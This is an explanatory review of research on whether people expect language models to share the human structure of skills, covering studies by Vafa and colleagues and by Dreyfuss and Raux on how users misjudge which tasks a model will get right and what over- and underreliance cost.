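# Do people expect language models to have human-like sets of skills, and what goes wrong when they do?

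## What it means to expect human-like skills from a language model

People judge one another's abilities mostly by inference. If someone can do calculus, we assume they can count the letters in a word. Large language models, the AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do calculus too, and a person who sees one do it may well assume it can also count letters. Models have made mistakes on that task. Whether such inferences are safe depends on skill structure, meaning which abilities go together and which tasks are harder than others for a given kind of mind or system.

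Human projection means predicting an AI system's success from what predicts success in people, such as how hard a task is for them. The habit is understandable because nobody can test a model on everything they might want from it, so users have to guess from the few requests they have seen it handle.

### Why the inference works for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, so those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have repeatedly found it across tests, populations and cultures. They summarize it with a general factor, or *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which looks for a similar factor in language models, puts the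 usual share in people at 40–60% of the variance. The rest comes from narrower abilities and noise, so a good arithmetic score makes a good vocabulary score more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Researchers disagree about why the correlations exist. Spearman suggested a common "mental energy". Krakauer reviews rival accounts, in which different tests draw on overlapping processes or abilities help one another develop during childhood. The dispute hardly matters for predicting what a person can do, since the correlations are there either way. It matters much more for a new kind of system such as a language model, because we can't tell whether the model has whatever produces the correlations in people if we don't know what that is.

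People also learn things in roughly the same order. Dubourg, Dheilly and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, describe human knowledge as nested, meaning that people who know little tend to know the common facts, and people who know rare facts usually know the common ones too. This is partly because some subjects build on others, as differential geometry can require calculus, and partly because textbooks and canonical works lead most learners along the same path.

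The researchers told 848 American adults that another participant had answered one trivia question correctly, and asked which of 14 further questions on the same theme (superheroes, American history or astronomy) that person had also got right. The participants' guessed totals were within two points of the actual score 49% of the time, compared with 23% by chance. The least knowledgeable 30% of participants did almost as well, at 46%, though they could answer only about one in 15 of the American history questions themselves. So, at least in trivia, people can use a single answer to estimate how much someone else knows, even when they know little about the subject themselves.

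People can also predict whether someone who knows one particular answer will know another. Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Who knows what?*, reanalyzed the same data and calculated, for each pair of questions, how often people who knew one answer also knew the other. These frequencies accounted for 75% of the variation in participants' average predictions.

Dubourg and colleagues found that knowledge is more tightly nested within a theme than across themes, and they mention savants, who may have very rare knowledge while lacking common knowledge. Calculus and letter counting are far apart, but an observer would still expect someone who can do calculus to count letters, mainly because nearly every adult can. Knowing that the person can do calculus adds almost nothing to that expectation. The inference rests on the fact that they are a person, so it doesn't carry over to a language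 model.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Skill structure" can refer to three claims. The correlation claim is that those who are better at one task tend to be better at another. The ordering claim is that tasks have the same order of difficulty for all who attempt them. The evidence claim is that success on one task is a reason to expect success on another.

It's easy to run them together because in a simple picture of ability they are all true at once. Mercier and colleagues give each person a single level of competence, θ, and each question a single difficulty, β. The probability of a correct answer is then

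Φ((θ − β)/ε)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1, and ε sets how much luck comes into it. A person whose competence exactly equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Because one θ serves for every question, people with a high θ do better across the board, which is the correlation claim. Because each question has one β, everybody faces the same order of difficulty. And a correct answer changes what an observer should believe about θ, by Bayes' rule:

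p(θ | β, S) ∝ p(S | β, θ) · p(θ)

Here S is success or failure, and p(θ) is what the observer believed about θ beforehand. The evidence claim is that success on a hard question shifts belief toward a high θ, which means better odds on all the other questions.

People seem to reason about each other in roughly this way. The model accounted for 90% of the variation in participants' average predictions, compared with 59% and 39% for two cruder rules of thumb. But the claims don't have to be true together. If everyone had the same θ, the questions would keep their order of difficulty, but an observer couldn't use a correct answer to predict who was likely to get the next question right.

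Real people can come close to this. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied children who sell goods in Indian markets. Undercover buyers asked for unusual quantities of two goods, paid with a large note and waited for the change. In Delhi, between 96% and 99% of the children got each transaction right by the second try. None wrote anything down, and very few had help. On a written school test, only 15% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

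The ordering claim holds very firmly among these children, who find market sums easy and written division hard. But the evidence claim barely holds. If 96% of a group pass the first task and 15% pass the second, learning that a child passed the first can raise the chance that they pass the second from 15% to at most 16%. A customer who saw a child do four operations in their head and concluded that the child could easily do long division would be wrong about five times in six.

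The ordering claim also fails when other children are included in the comparison. In a later round, Banerjee and colleagues also tested schoolchildren with no selling experience, using a pretend market with a time limit and no pen or paper.

| Delhi children, later round | Market transactions correct | Spoken abstract problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children working in markets | 85% | 45% |
| Schoolchildren with no selling experience | 10% | 59% |

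Problems that one group of children finds easy are hard for the other. The comparison is imperfect because a pretend market may be strange or exciting for a child who has never worked in a real one. So the researchers also tried a word problem about a boy shopping for vegetables, which should be familiar to both groups. On the first attempt, 36% of the working children solved it, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren.

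The correlation claim may still be true within each group. The quicker children may do better at both kinds of arithmetic, and the group percentages don't show whether they do. Within a single population, the correlation claim and the evidence claim are nearly equivalent, because if two tasks correlate positively, passing one raises the odds of passing the other. But when an observer learns the correlation in one population and applies it to a member of another, the correlation claim can be true and the evidence claim false. A teacher who knows only schoolchildren makes this mistake when judging a market seller, and anyone who knows only people is in the same position when judging a language model.

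A correlation between skills across individuals is also a limited guide to any single mind. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults do nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days and tested whether a person's good days on one task were also good days on the others. The general factor was much weaker within persons than between them, and the pattern of correlations differed from person to person. By analogy, even if better models were better at everything, a user would still not know where a particular model is weak.

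### Early statements of the worry

People suspected that machines might not share the human pattern of skills long before there were language models. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that much of what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving around in the real world. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates for the machines of 1991, but they directly contradict the ordering claim. Moravec also gave an example against the evidence claim, a medical diagnosis program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, which is a mistake no doctor would need to be tested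 for.

Another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, considered how people judge machines. He distinguishes performance, meaning success at a specific task, from competence, the wider ability that a person who succeeded at the task would have. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) pointed to chess programs that beat every human player but could not explain to a learner why one move was better than another. He also pointed to image-labeling software that could correctly report a baby with a stuffed toy, but might also have reported a baby when shown a grotesque collage of body parts.

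Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, described how people make this error, which amounts to human projection. They hear that a system has performed some task, think of the general competence a person would need to perform it, and credit the system with that competence. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks applied this account to language models and said the resulting estimates are usually "wildly overinflated".

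However, Brooks was arguing from examples and hadn't measured what observers believe. The same piece also claims that language models cannot reason at all, which looks less credible now, but the distinction holds without that claim. It also applies to failures, which Brooks did not stress. Someone who sees a model fail at something trivial may conclude, as they would about a person, that it can't do anything difficult.

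In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems in AI safety, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) wrote that models' capabilities may have a different "shape" from human ones, even when models and people get the same average score on a test. For example, GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, counted less accurately when the right answer was a less common number such as 83 than when it was 100, whereas a person who can count to 100 can also count to 83. They also noted that Google's Gemini 1.5 could learn to translate into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching materials supplied with the request, a task that might take a person several weeks.

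Anwar and colleagues saw people's difficulty in predicting what a model will do as the main consequence. They also warned against careless use of tests designed for humans. This warning follows from the evidence claim. An exam for trainee doctors tests a small part of what a doctor must know, so it works only if people who know that part usually know the rest.

### What a wrong expectation costs

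Calibration is how closely someone's estimate of the chance of success matches the actual success rate. Suppose a paralegal asks a model to translate contract clauses and to count how many clauses in a contract mention a deadline. The model gets 95% of the translations right, but only 60% of the counts. The paralegal has seen some excellent translations and expects 95% on both tasks, which is perfectly calibrated for the translations but 35 points too high for the counts.

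If the paralegal now accepts every count, 40 in 100 will be wrong. This is overreliance, which means accepting a system's work when it is wrong or worse than the alternative. Work that is sometimes wrong can still be better than the alternative. If the paralegal's own counts would be right only half the time, handing over the job is sensible, and the mistake is failing to check the results.

Underreliance is refusing a system's work when it is right, or better than the alternative. For example, a colleague who happens to see the model miscount something first might decide it is hopeless and translate everything by hand, getting 85 clauses in 100 correct. The model would have gotten ten more right, but probably no one notices, because there are no model translations to compare with.

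Getting the average right is not enough to avoid this. A third paralegal, with equal numbers of both jobs, might expect the model to succeed about 78% of the time on each, which is almost exactly right for the whole pile. But that expectation gives the paralegal no reason to hand over the translations and keep the counting, or to check one more carefully than the other. A user making those decisions needs to know how the model's success differs from task to task, which people normally infer from how human skills are structured.

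Whether people expect language models to have the human skill structure is a separate question from whether the models have it. Experiments on people's beliefs can answer the first question, but the second requires testing the models. Human projection causes harm when people expect this structure and the models lack it, which could be true for one of the three claims and not the others.

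## Measuring what people infer from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these inferences directly. Suppose someone has to judge whether a model *f* will answer a question *x* correctly. They start with a belief b(x | f), a probability between 0 and 1. Then they see the model answer a different question, x′, and their belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The human generalization function is the rule that gives this second belief, and the change is

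Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Someone who gives the model a 60% chance beforehand and a 75% chance afterward has a Δ of 15 points. If they think the two questions are unrelated, Δ is zero. The definition leaves open whether people follow Bayes' rule and whether they reason about a model as they would about a person.

### The survey

The researchers took their questions from two collections that developers use to test language models. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from mathematics and literature to law and business. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks chosen because they were difficult for models. The researchers used 22 of these tasks, dropping six that people would struggle to understand. They also removed any question longer than 750 characters, which left 16,347 questions in 79 tasks.

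Respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and each judged 15 pairs of questions after passing two comprehension checks. For each pair, they read question x and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. Then they saw how a model had answered the other question, x′, and could revise their estimate for x. The survey never named the model, so its reputation couldn't influence respondents, though some may have had a particular product in mind anyway.

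The researchers first tried random pairs of questions, and most of the time people gave the same estimate twice. This isn't surprising, because two random questions from such a broad collection usually have little in common. Knowing that a model got a question about a TV sitcom right seems useless for predicting whether it can do basic arithmetic.

If respondents had thought the model had a single level of competence, as in the simple picture of ability described earlier, every answer would have changed their beliefs about every other question at least a little. Either they didn't think of models that way, or the changes were too small to report.

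Most randomly chosen pairs would not have changed people's beliefs, so the researchers searched for pairs that would. They ran the survey in seven stages. After each one, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. They drew most pairs for the next stage from the 10% that BERT rated most likely to do so, and the rest from outside that group in case the predictions were missing some. This is called a bandit method, after a gambler who divides their money between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

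The seven stages produced 18,480 examples. In a final round, the researchers collected at least eight responses to each of 492 further pairs and recorded the majority response, bringing the total to 18,972. They set these 492 pairs aside to test predictions. Pairs that change beliefs are heavily overrepresented in the dataset, so it is better for studying which answers change people's beliefs than for estimating how often an ordinary user changes their mind.

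### Which answers changed people's minds

These changes in belief were fairly predictable. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen pair of questions that changed beliefs higher than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A baseline given only whether the model had answered x′ correctly reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. BERT, given the text of both questions, reached 0.81. So people saw connections that the task labels don't capture, such as one between a chemistry question and a question about metabolism.

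The 0.81 probably overstates BERT's performance, however. About two-thirds of the test pairs came from the top 1% of BERT's earlier rankings of how likely pairs were to change beliefs, and the rest came from the bottom 1%. The test left out pairs in the middle, which should be the hardest to predict. BERT also predicted only whether a belief would change, not by how much.

The researchers then used BERT to predict belief changes for 10,000 random pairs, once assuming that the model had answered x′ correctly and once assuming that it hadn't. The average probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both numbers may be too high for random pairs, since BERT had learned from a sample with many belief changes, but the survey responses also showed more frequent changes after wrong answers.

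This could reflect sound reasoning rather than prejudice against machines. In one example, the model answers a basic question about color, and the respondent must judge whether it can answer a complex chemistry question. BERT predicted that a right answer about color would probably not change the respondent's judgment, while a wrong one was more likely to.

Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong model gets the color question right 99% of the time and a weak one 90%. By Bayes' rule, a right answer raises the probability that the model is strong from 50% to only 52%:

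0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

A wrong answer lowers it to 9%:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 0.09

The asymmetry would be reversed for a question that only strong models can answer. So respondents may have reacted more to failures because they expected the model to get most of the questions right. The quality of that reasoning depends on how well they can judge which questions are easy for a model, and *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) presents evidence that people rely heavily on how hard the questions are for humans.

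Some of the respondents' explanations fit this account. One wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question". Another wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", which sounds more like a belief about computers than about people. The human generalization function describes whatever inferences people make, including ones unrelated to human skills.

Some of these inferences were wrong. Vafa and colleagues give three examples involving Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta. In each, people who saw the model answer one question correctly became more confident that it would answer another correctly, but it got the second question wrong.

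- The model answered an economics question about how much of any extra income people save, but failed to work out a string of small sums and products whose answer is −3.
- It kept track of three friends as they swapped positions in a soccer match, but failed on an almost identical problem with different starting positions.
- It knew what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to say which of two people had done something clearly wrong, when one had stabbed somebody in the heart and the other had taken away their son's games as a punishment.

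The soccer example is the hardest to explain by differences in what is difficult for models and for people, because its two problems require the same skill. But the researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that such failures happened, not how common they were.

### Performance on the questions people choose

A wrong inference does no harm until someone acts on it. To describe what happens then, the researchers defined human-deployed performance. An ordinary benchmark uses a fixed set of questions. If p(x) is the weight on question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it's wrong, the model's score is

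Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Human-deployed performance replaces the fixed weights with h(x | f), the share of a model's use that people give to question x:

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

The important difference is that h depends on the model. People use a model where they think it will succeed, so changing the model can change which questions they ask it.

The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A can do all arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do all arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as Model A on every question. Someone who tries Model A works out that it can only do arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets the right answer 100% of the time. Someone who tries Model B sees it handle multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do all mathematics. If they then use it equally for arithmetic and both kinds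 of calculus, 67% of its answers are right.

The 67% depends on the mix of questions the user asks. If 90% were arithmetic and 5% were in each kind of calculus, B would get 95% right. A percentage also doesn't show how much useful work B does. With 100 questions of each type, A's user gets 100 right answers, while B's user gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts α, A is worth 100 and B is worth 200 − 100α. So B is worse than A only if α is greater than 1, meaning a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

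The researchers also proved that this kind of reversal is possible for any two models where the better one gets everything right that the weaker one does, but still makes at least one mistake, and the weaker one gets at least one question right. Under some pattern of use, the weaker model will perform better. The proof assumes that people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right. Nobody uses models like that, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice.

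A benchmark can also mislead users who infer nothing from one answer to another. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge, with a pylon at each task the model has mastered and weaker planks in between. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters, the average span is 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so they experience an average span of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If benchmarks count gaps equally while users' tasks fall anywhere along the bridge, users will meet the model's weaknesses more often than the benchmark suggests. Doubling the number of pylons shortens every span, but users still spend 80% of their time on the longer ones.

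In Gans's model, a user who could see the pylons would cross only the short spans, and might benefit from a system that would be too risky to use without seeing them. People don't have that view, so they rely on the human generalization function, inferring from some of a system's answers how it will do on other questions. A language model whose successes and failures match those inferences is easier to use well, even if its average score is no higher.

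### Scoring eight models

To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues used a score they call weighted generalized accuracy. It rewards confidence in questions the model gets right and doubt about questions it gets wrong. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the observer's belief that the model will be right, the score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

An observer who is 70% confident that the model will answer correctly scores 0.7 if it does and 0.3α if it doesn't. The researchers averaged these scores over many pairs of questions and divided by the highest average possible for that model, so an observer with perfect foresight would score 1.

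The weight α represents how much a mistake matters. If using a right answer gains 1 and using a wrong one loses α, the expected gain from using the model is b − α(1 − b). This is positive when b is above α/(1 + α), which the researchers call the deployment threshold. When α is 1, it makes sense to use the model whenever it's more likely than not to be right. An α of 9 gives a threshold of 90%, and an α of 99, which might suit medical advice, gives 99%.

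Here are the scores for five of the eight models. The number in brackets is each model's size in billions of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Deployment threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
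| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds, fell behind four others at 95%, and scored lowest at 99%. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence, and that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to ask it.

### How much the reversal means

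The reversal from best to worst at the 99% threshold comes from a difference of only 1.3 points. When α is 99, wrong answers count for so much that the score is almost exactly the observer's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means observers gave it, on average, a roughly 62% chance of getting those questions right. Alpaca's 0.392 means they gave it about 61%.

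The researchers estimated these scores from 500 random pairs and gave no margins of error. If GPT-4 got a fifth of the questions wrong, for example, its score at 99% would depend mostly on about 100 pairs. If beliefs about those questions had a standard deviation of 13 points, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, as large as the gap. However, the eight models' ranking at 99% is almost the reverse of their ranking at 50%, which is unlikely to be pure chance.

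That pattern has a fairly mundane explanation, though. The researchers simulated people's beliefs about these 500 pairs instead of asking people for them. Where BERT predicted no change, the simulated observer kept their original belief. Otherwise the researchers adjusted it, using the average beliefs that survey respondents had reported after right and wrong answers. The simulated beliefs therefore depended only on whether the model being tested got x′ right, and not on anything else about that model. A more accurate model gets x′ right more often, so the simulated observers become more confident in it generally, including about the questions it will get wrong. The same could happen with a very knowledgeable person, so the pattern isn't good evidence that the model's skills are arranged in an unusual way.

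The score also doesn't reflect how many mistakes each model makes, because the researchers divided it by the best score possible for that model. Suppose one model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and observers are 62% confident in those answers, while another gets 60 wrong and observers are 61% confident in those. The first model scores slightly worse at the 99% threshold. But if people used each model in proportion to their confidence, they would accept about 12 wrong answers from the first and 37 from the second. GPT-4 could therefore have the lowest weighted accuracy of the eight models and still be the safest to use, because weighted accuracy doesn't measure human-deployed performance.

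GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold needs similar care, because GPT-4 could have come first just by being right more often, without being any easier to predict. An observer who can't tell which questions a model will get right, and gives it a 62% chance on every one, would score 0.57 with a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.46 with one that is right 35% of the time. That is close to the range in the table.

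The researchers repeated the comparison with cross-entropy, a score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. GPT-4 was again best at 50% and worst at 99%, though it was still best at 95%. This suggests that the reversal doesn't depend on the exact formula, but it doesn't test the simulated beliefs, which were the same in both comparisons.

All eight models also date from around 2023, and the researchers expected people to make different inferences as they got to know language models better. The survey is more convincing as evidence of how people generalized at the time than as a ranking of models, and it gives little reason to think that choosing a weaker model is safer.

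### Do the same inferences work better for people?

The main survey covered only language models, so it can't show whether people judge models less accurately than they judge each other. Vafa and colleagues tested this separately on a small scale, using high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. They collected 300 answers from 15 people, along with answers from language models. Survey respondents then saw an answer to one question and estimated the chance of a correct answer to another. The respondents knew the answers came from either people or AI systems, but not which.

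The researchers sorted the estimates into three bands: below 30%, 30% to 70%, and above 70%. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the answers came from people, but the relationship was less clear for language models. Confident predictions of both success and failure were right more often for people than for models.

MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), a news article about the study, reports more broadly that participants did well at judging people and much worse at judging models. That claim seems to rest on this small test, which covered two of the 79 tasks. The test's strength is that respondents didn't know who had answered, so they couldn't apply one rule to people and another to machines. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from the answers and not from attitudes toward AI. This also means the test can't show whether people would use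 the same rule if they knew they were judging a machine.

### Evidence since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with newer models or published a new analysis of its data. The closest recent experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), tested whether impressions of an AI system carry over between whole tasks. In it, 240 American adults worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Each task had ten rounds, and after every round participants saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

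Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Some of this could be because some participants were more optimistic about every task. But when the researchers left the ending belief out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. That is harder to explain by participants' general optimism, because the order of tasks was random.

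The researchers assumed that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since a system that does well at one task may well be better than average at others. In this experiment, though, carrying impressions over was bound to mislead participants, who had no way of knowing that the three accuracy levels were fixed. The 90% task could only be preceded or followed by a worse one, and the 30% task by a better one.

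In the earlier survey by Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, respondents didn't change their estimates for most random pairs of questions. The results may differ because participants here had seen ten answers on a task, not one. Small changes in belief may also go unreported. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalyzed the ten-answer experiment and found that 67.3% of belief reports didn't change after feedback, even though the feedback and the reports concerned the same task. Some people may not have changed their minds, while others may have rounded their answers or not bothered to move the slider. So respondents in the earlier survey who left an estimate unchanged didn't necessarily think the questions were unrelated.

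The reanalysis also supports the asymmetry between right and wrong answers. Biswas and colleagues found that the odds of a report changing were about 12% lower after a right answer than after a wrong one, even after allowing for how surprising the feedback was. The difference is modest, and it may be partly because some participants were already so confident that they had little room to move up.

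Specialists may make the same inferences as everyone else. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers who replace human participants with language models that a model that can define a metaphor may be unable to recognize one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that an exam designed for people can reveal a model's understanding only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

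It's less certain that changing what people infer would change what they do. Mistaken beliefs can lower human-deployed performance only if they affect use. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used an AI tool less when they saw it make more errors. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks affected how well people expected the tool to perform, but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it.

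## Testing whether people expect human-hard tasks to be hard for the model

The survey by Vafa and colleagues showed which answers changed people's minds, but it didn't measure how hard each question was for people, so it couldn't show whether respondents were judging the model by human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested this directly in *Human Learning about AI*. They measured the difficulty of several hundred mathematics questions by the share of people who got each one wrong, then asked other people how likely ChatGPT was to get the questions right.

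### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux begin with how people judge one another, which they describe with an "ability model". It is a more general version of the simple picture of ability described earlier. They write p(θ, δ) for the chance that a solver of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ, and don't commit to a formula for it. They only require three things:

- Abler solvers do at least as well on every task.
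- Every solver does at least as well on an easier task as on a harder one.
- A success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

To see how the last requirement works, suppose an observer thinks a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver succeeds 95% of the time on an easy task and 70% on a hard one. A weak solver succeeds 80% and 20% of the time. If the observer sees a success on the hard task, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the solver is strong:

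0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) ≈ 0.78

The same calculation works for the other outcomes. The last column gives the chance of success on another hard task, which Dreyfuss and Raux later asked people to estimate.

| What the observer sees | Chance the solver is strong | Chance of success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Success on a hard task | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Success on an easy task | 0.54 | 0.47 |
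| Failure on a hard task | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Failure on an easy task | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The easy success barely changes anything, like the right answer to the color question in the earlier example.

Dreyfuss and Raux express the last requirement with ratios. The strong solver's success rate divided by the weak solver's should rise with difficulty, and in this example it rises from about 1.2 on the easy task to 3.5 on the hard one. In the paper, the equivalent ratio for failures falls as tasks get harder. This looks like a slip, because a falling ratio would make failures on hard tasks more damaging than failures on easy ones, and the researchers conclude the opposite. In the example, the failure ratio rises from 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 on the easy task to 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 on the hard one.

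It also rises in the logistic model, a standard formula in educational testing that Dreyfuss and Raux cite as meeting their requirements. If θ′ is the higher ability and θ the lower, the ratio of failure rates is

(1 + e^(θ − δ)) / (1 + e^(θ′ − δ))

As δ grows, this climbs toward 1. Everyone fails an impossible task, so failing it reveals nothing about the solver.

If a multiple-choice question is so hard that everybody guesses, a right answer is just luck. The requirement therefore holds only within a range of difficulty, and the hardest school questions may fall outside it.

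### The degree of projection

The ability model could describe a machine as well as a person. Human projection comes in when an observer has to decide how hard a task is for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that the observer assumes as

δ̃ = λ · δ_H + (1 − λ) · δ_A

Here δ_H is the task's difficulty for humans and δ_A is its actual difficulty for the AI system. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Someone with a λ of 1 assumes the task is as hard for the AI as it is for humans, and someone with a λ of 0 judges the AI's difficulty correctly. If a task has a difficulty of 80 for people and 20 for the AI, a person with a λ of 0.5 will expect it to have a difficulty of 50 for the AI.

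It may seem odd to include δ_A, since the observer doesn't know it. Dreyfuss and Raux suppose that the observer has a rough impression of it, which is right on average but noisy. The observer starts from the assumption that the AI's difficulty is somewhere near human difficulty, and then moves part of the way toward this impression. If σ_s is the noise in the impression, and σ_H is how far the observer thinks the AI's difficulty could stray from the human one, then

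λ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_H²)

If the impression has three times the variance of the starting assumption, λ is 0.75, and if someone has no impression, λ is 1. So in this account, people project because they know little about the AI, and they should project less as they learn more.

Dreyfuss and Raux derived two predictions from the model. First, people should be less confident in an AI on questions that humans find harder. Second, after seeing the AI answer one question, people should raise their expectations more if it gets a hard question right than if it gets an easy one right, and lower them more if it gets an easy question wrong than if it gets a hard one wrong. The researchers registered versions of both predictions in November 2023, just before they ran the experiment, in a plan titled *Human Learning about AI Performance*.

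### What people expected of ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, and gave them to adults recruited online. The questions ranged from fourth grade to high school level, and each received about 41 answers on average. Nearly everyone got the easiest questions right, but only about 21% of answers to the hardest tenth were correct, roughly what guessing would achieve.

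In August 2023 the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. But it missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including those that almost every adult got right. Its success rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each extra point of human difficulty. The standard error was about as large, so human difficulty may have been weakly related to ChatGPT's success rate or not related at all.

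Next, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a randomly chosen test-taker's. Neither group knew about the other, and the researchers never mentioned difficulty. Each participant tried ten questions and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the test-taker, had answered each one correctly. Participants earned small bonuses for right answers and accurate predictions.

| | Predicting ChatGPT | Predicting a person |
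|---|---|---|
| Average belief | 80% | 64% |
| Belief on the easiest questions | about 90% | about 85% |
| Belief on the hardest questions | about 65% | about 30% |
| Change in belief per extra point of human difficulty | −0.32 | −0.66 |

If 20% of people get one question wrong and 70% get another wrong, participants thought ChatGPT was about 16 percentage points less likely to answer the second one correctly. They thought a person was 33 points less likely to do so. The correct difference for a person is 50 points, because human difficulty is the share of people who fail. So participants gave too little weight to human difficulty when predicting people, and too much when predicting ChatGPT.

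On average, participants estimated ChatGPT's success rate almost exactly right, but their estimates were roughly 10 points too high on the easiest questions and 15 points too low on the hardest. They had almost no idea which questions it would get right. When they were 10 points more confident of a correct answer, the success rate was only 0.6 points higher for ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 points higher for a person.

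Dreyfuss and Raux also report that people's beliefs explained 39% of the variation in human performance but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. This comparison exaggerates the gap because a single right or wrong answer is much harder to predict than an average. Human performance was measured as the share of people who got each question right, while ChatGPT answered each question only once.

Two features of the experiment may have encouraged projection. Participants had just tried to solve each question themselves, so they had a recent sense of how hard it was for a person. Only about a quarter of those predicting ChatGPT's performance had ever used AI, so the results mostly describe newcomers in late 2023. Regular users might rely less on how hard a question is for people.

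*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence of projection with a later model, GPT-4o, but it concerns choices, not skills. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Someone could make that mistake without having any view about which tasks are hard for the model.

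### What one answer changed

The slope of −0.32 shows that people expected ChatGPT to partly share the human order of difficulty, which is the ordering claim. It doesn't show whether they would treat one of its answers as evidence about another. To find out, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants predict ChatGPT's performance on one of the ten hardest questions, then told them whether it had correctly answered a different question, which was either easy or hard. Participants then gave a new prediction for the first question. The group predicting people did the same with another person's answers.

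The results fit the ability model. A right answer to a typical hard question raised people's belief in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a right answer to a typical easy one. A wrong answer to an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than a wrong answer to a hard one. When a person gave the answers, the differences were about 16 and 11 points. Yet ChatGPT failed the questions that are easy for people about as often as it failed any others.

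Difficulty mattered more for successes than for failures. The same imbalance appears in the earlier example of strong and weak solvers, where the difference between a hard and an easy task is 12 points after a success and 4 after a failure. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows that sound reasoning about ability can produce this imbalance.

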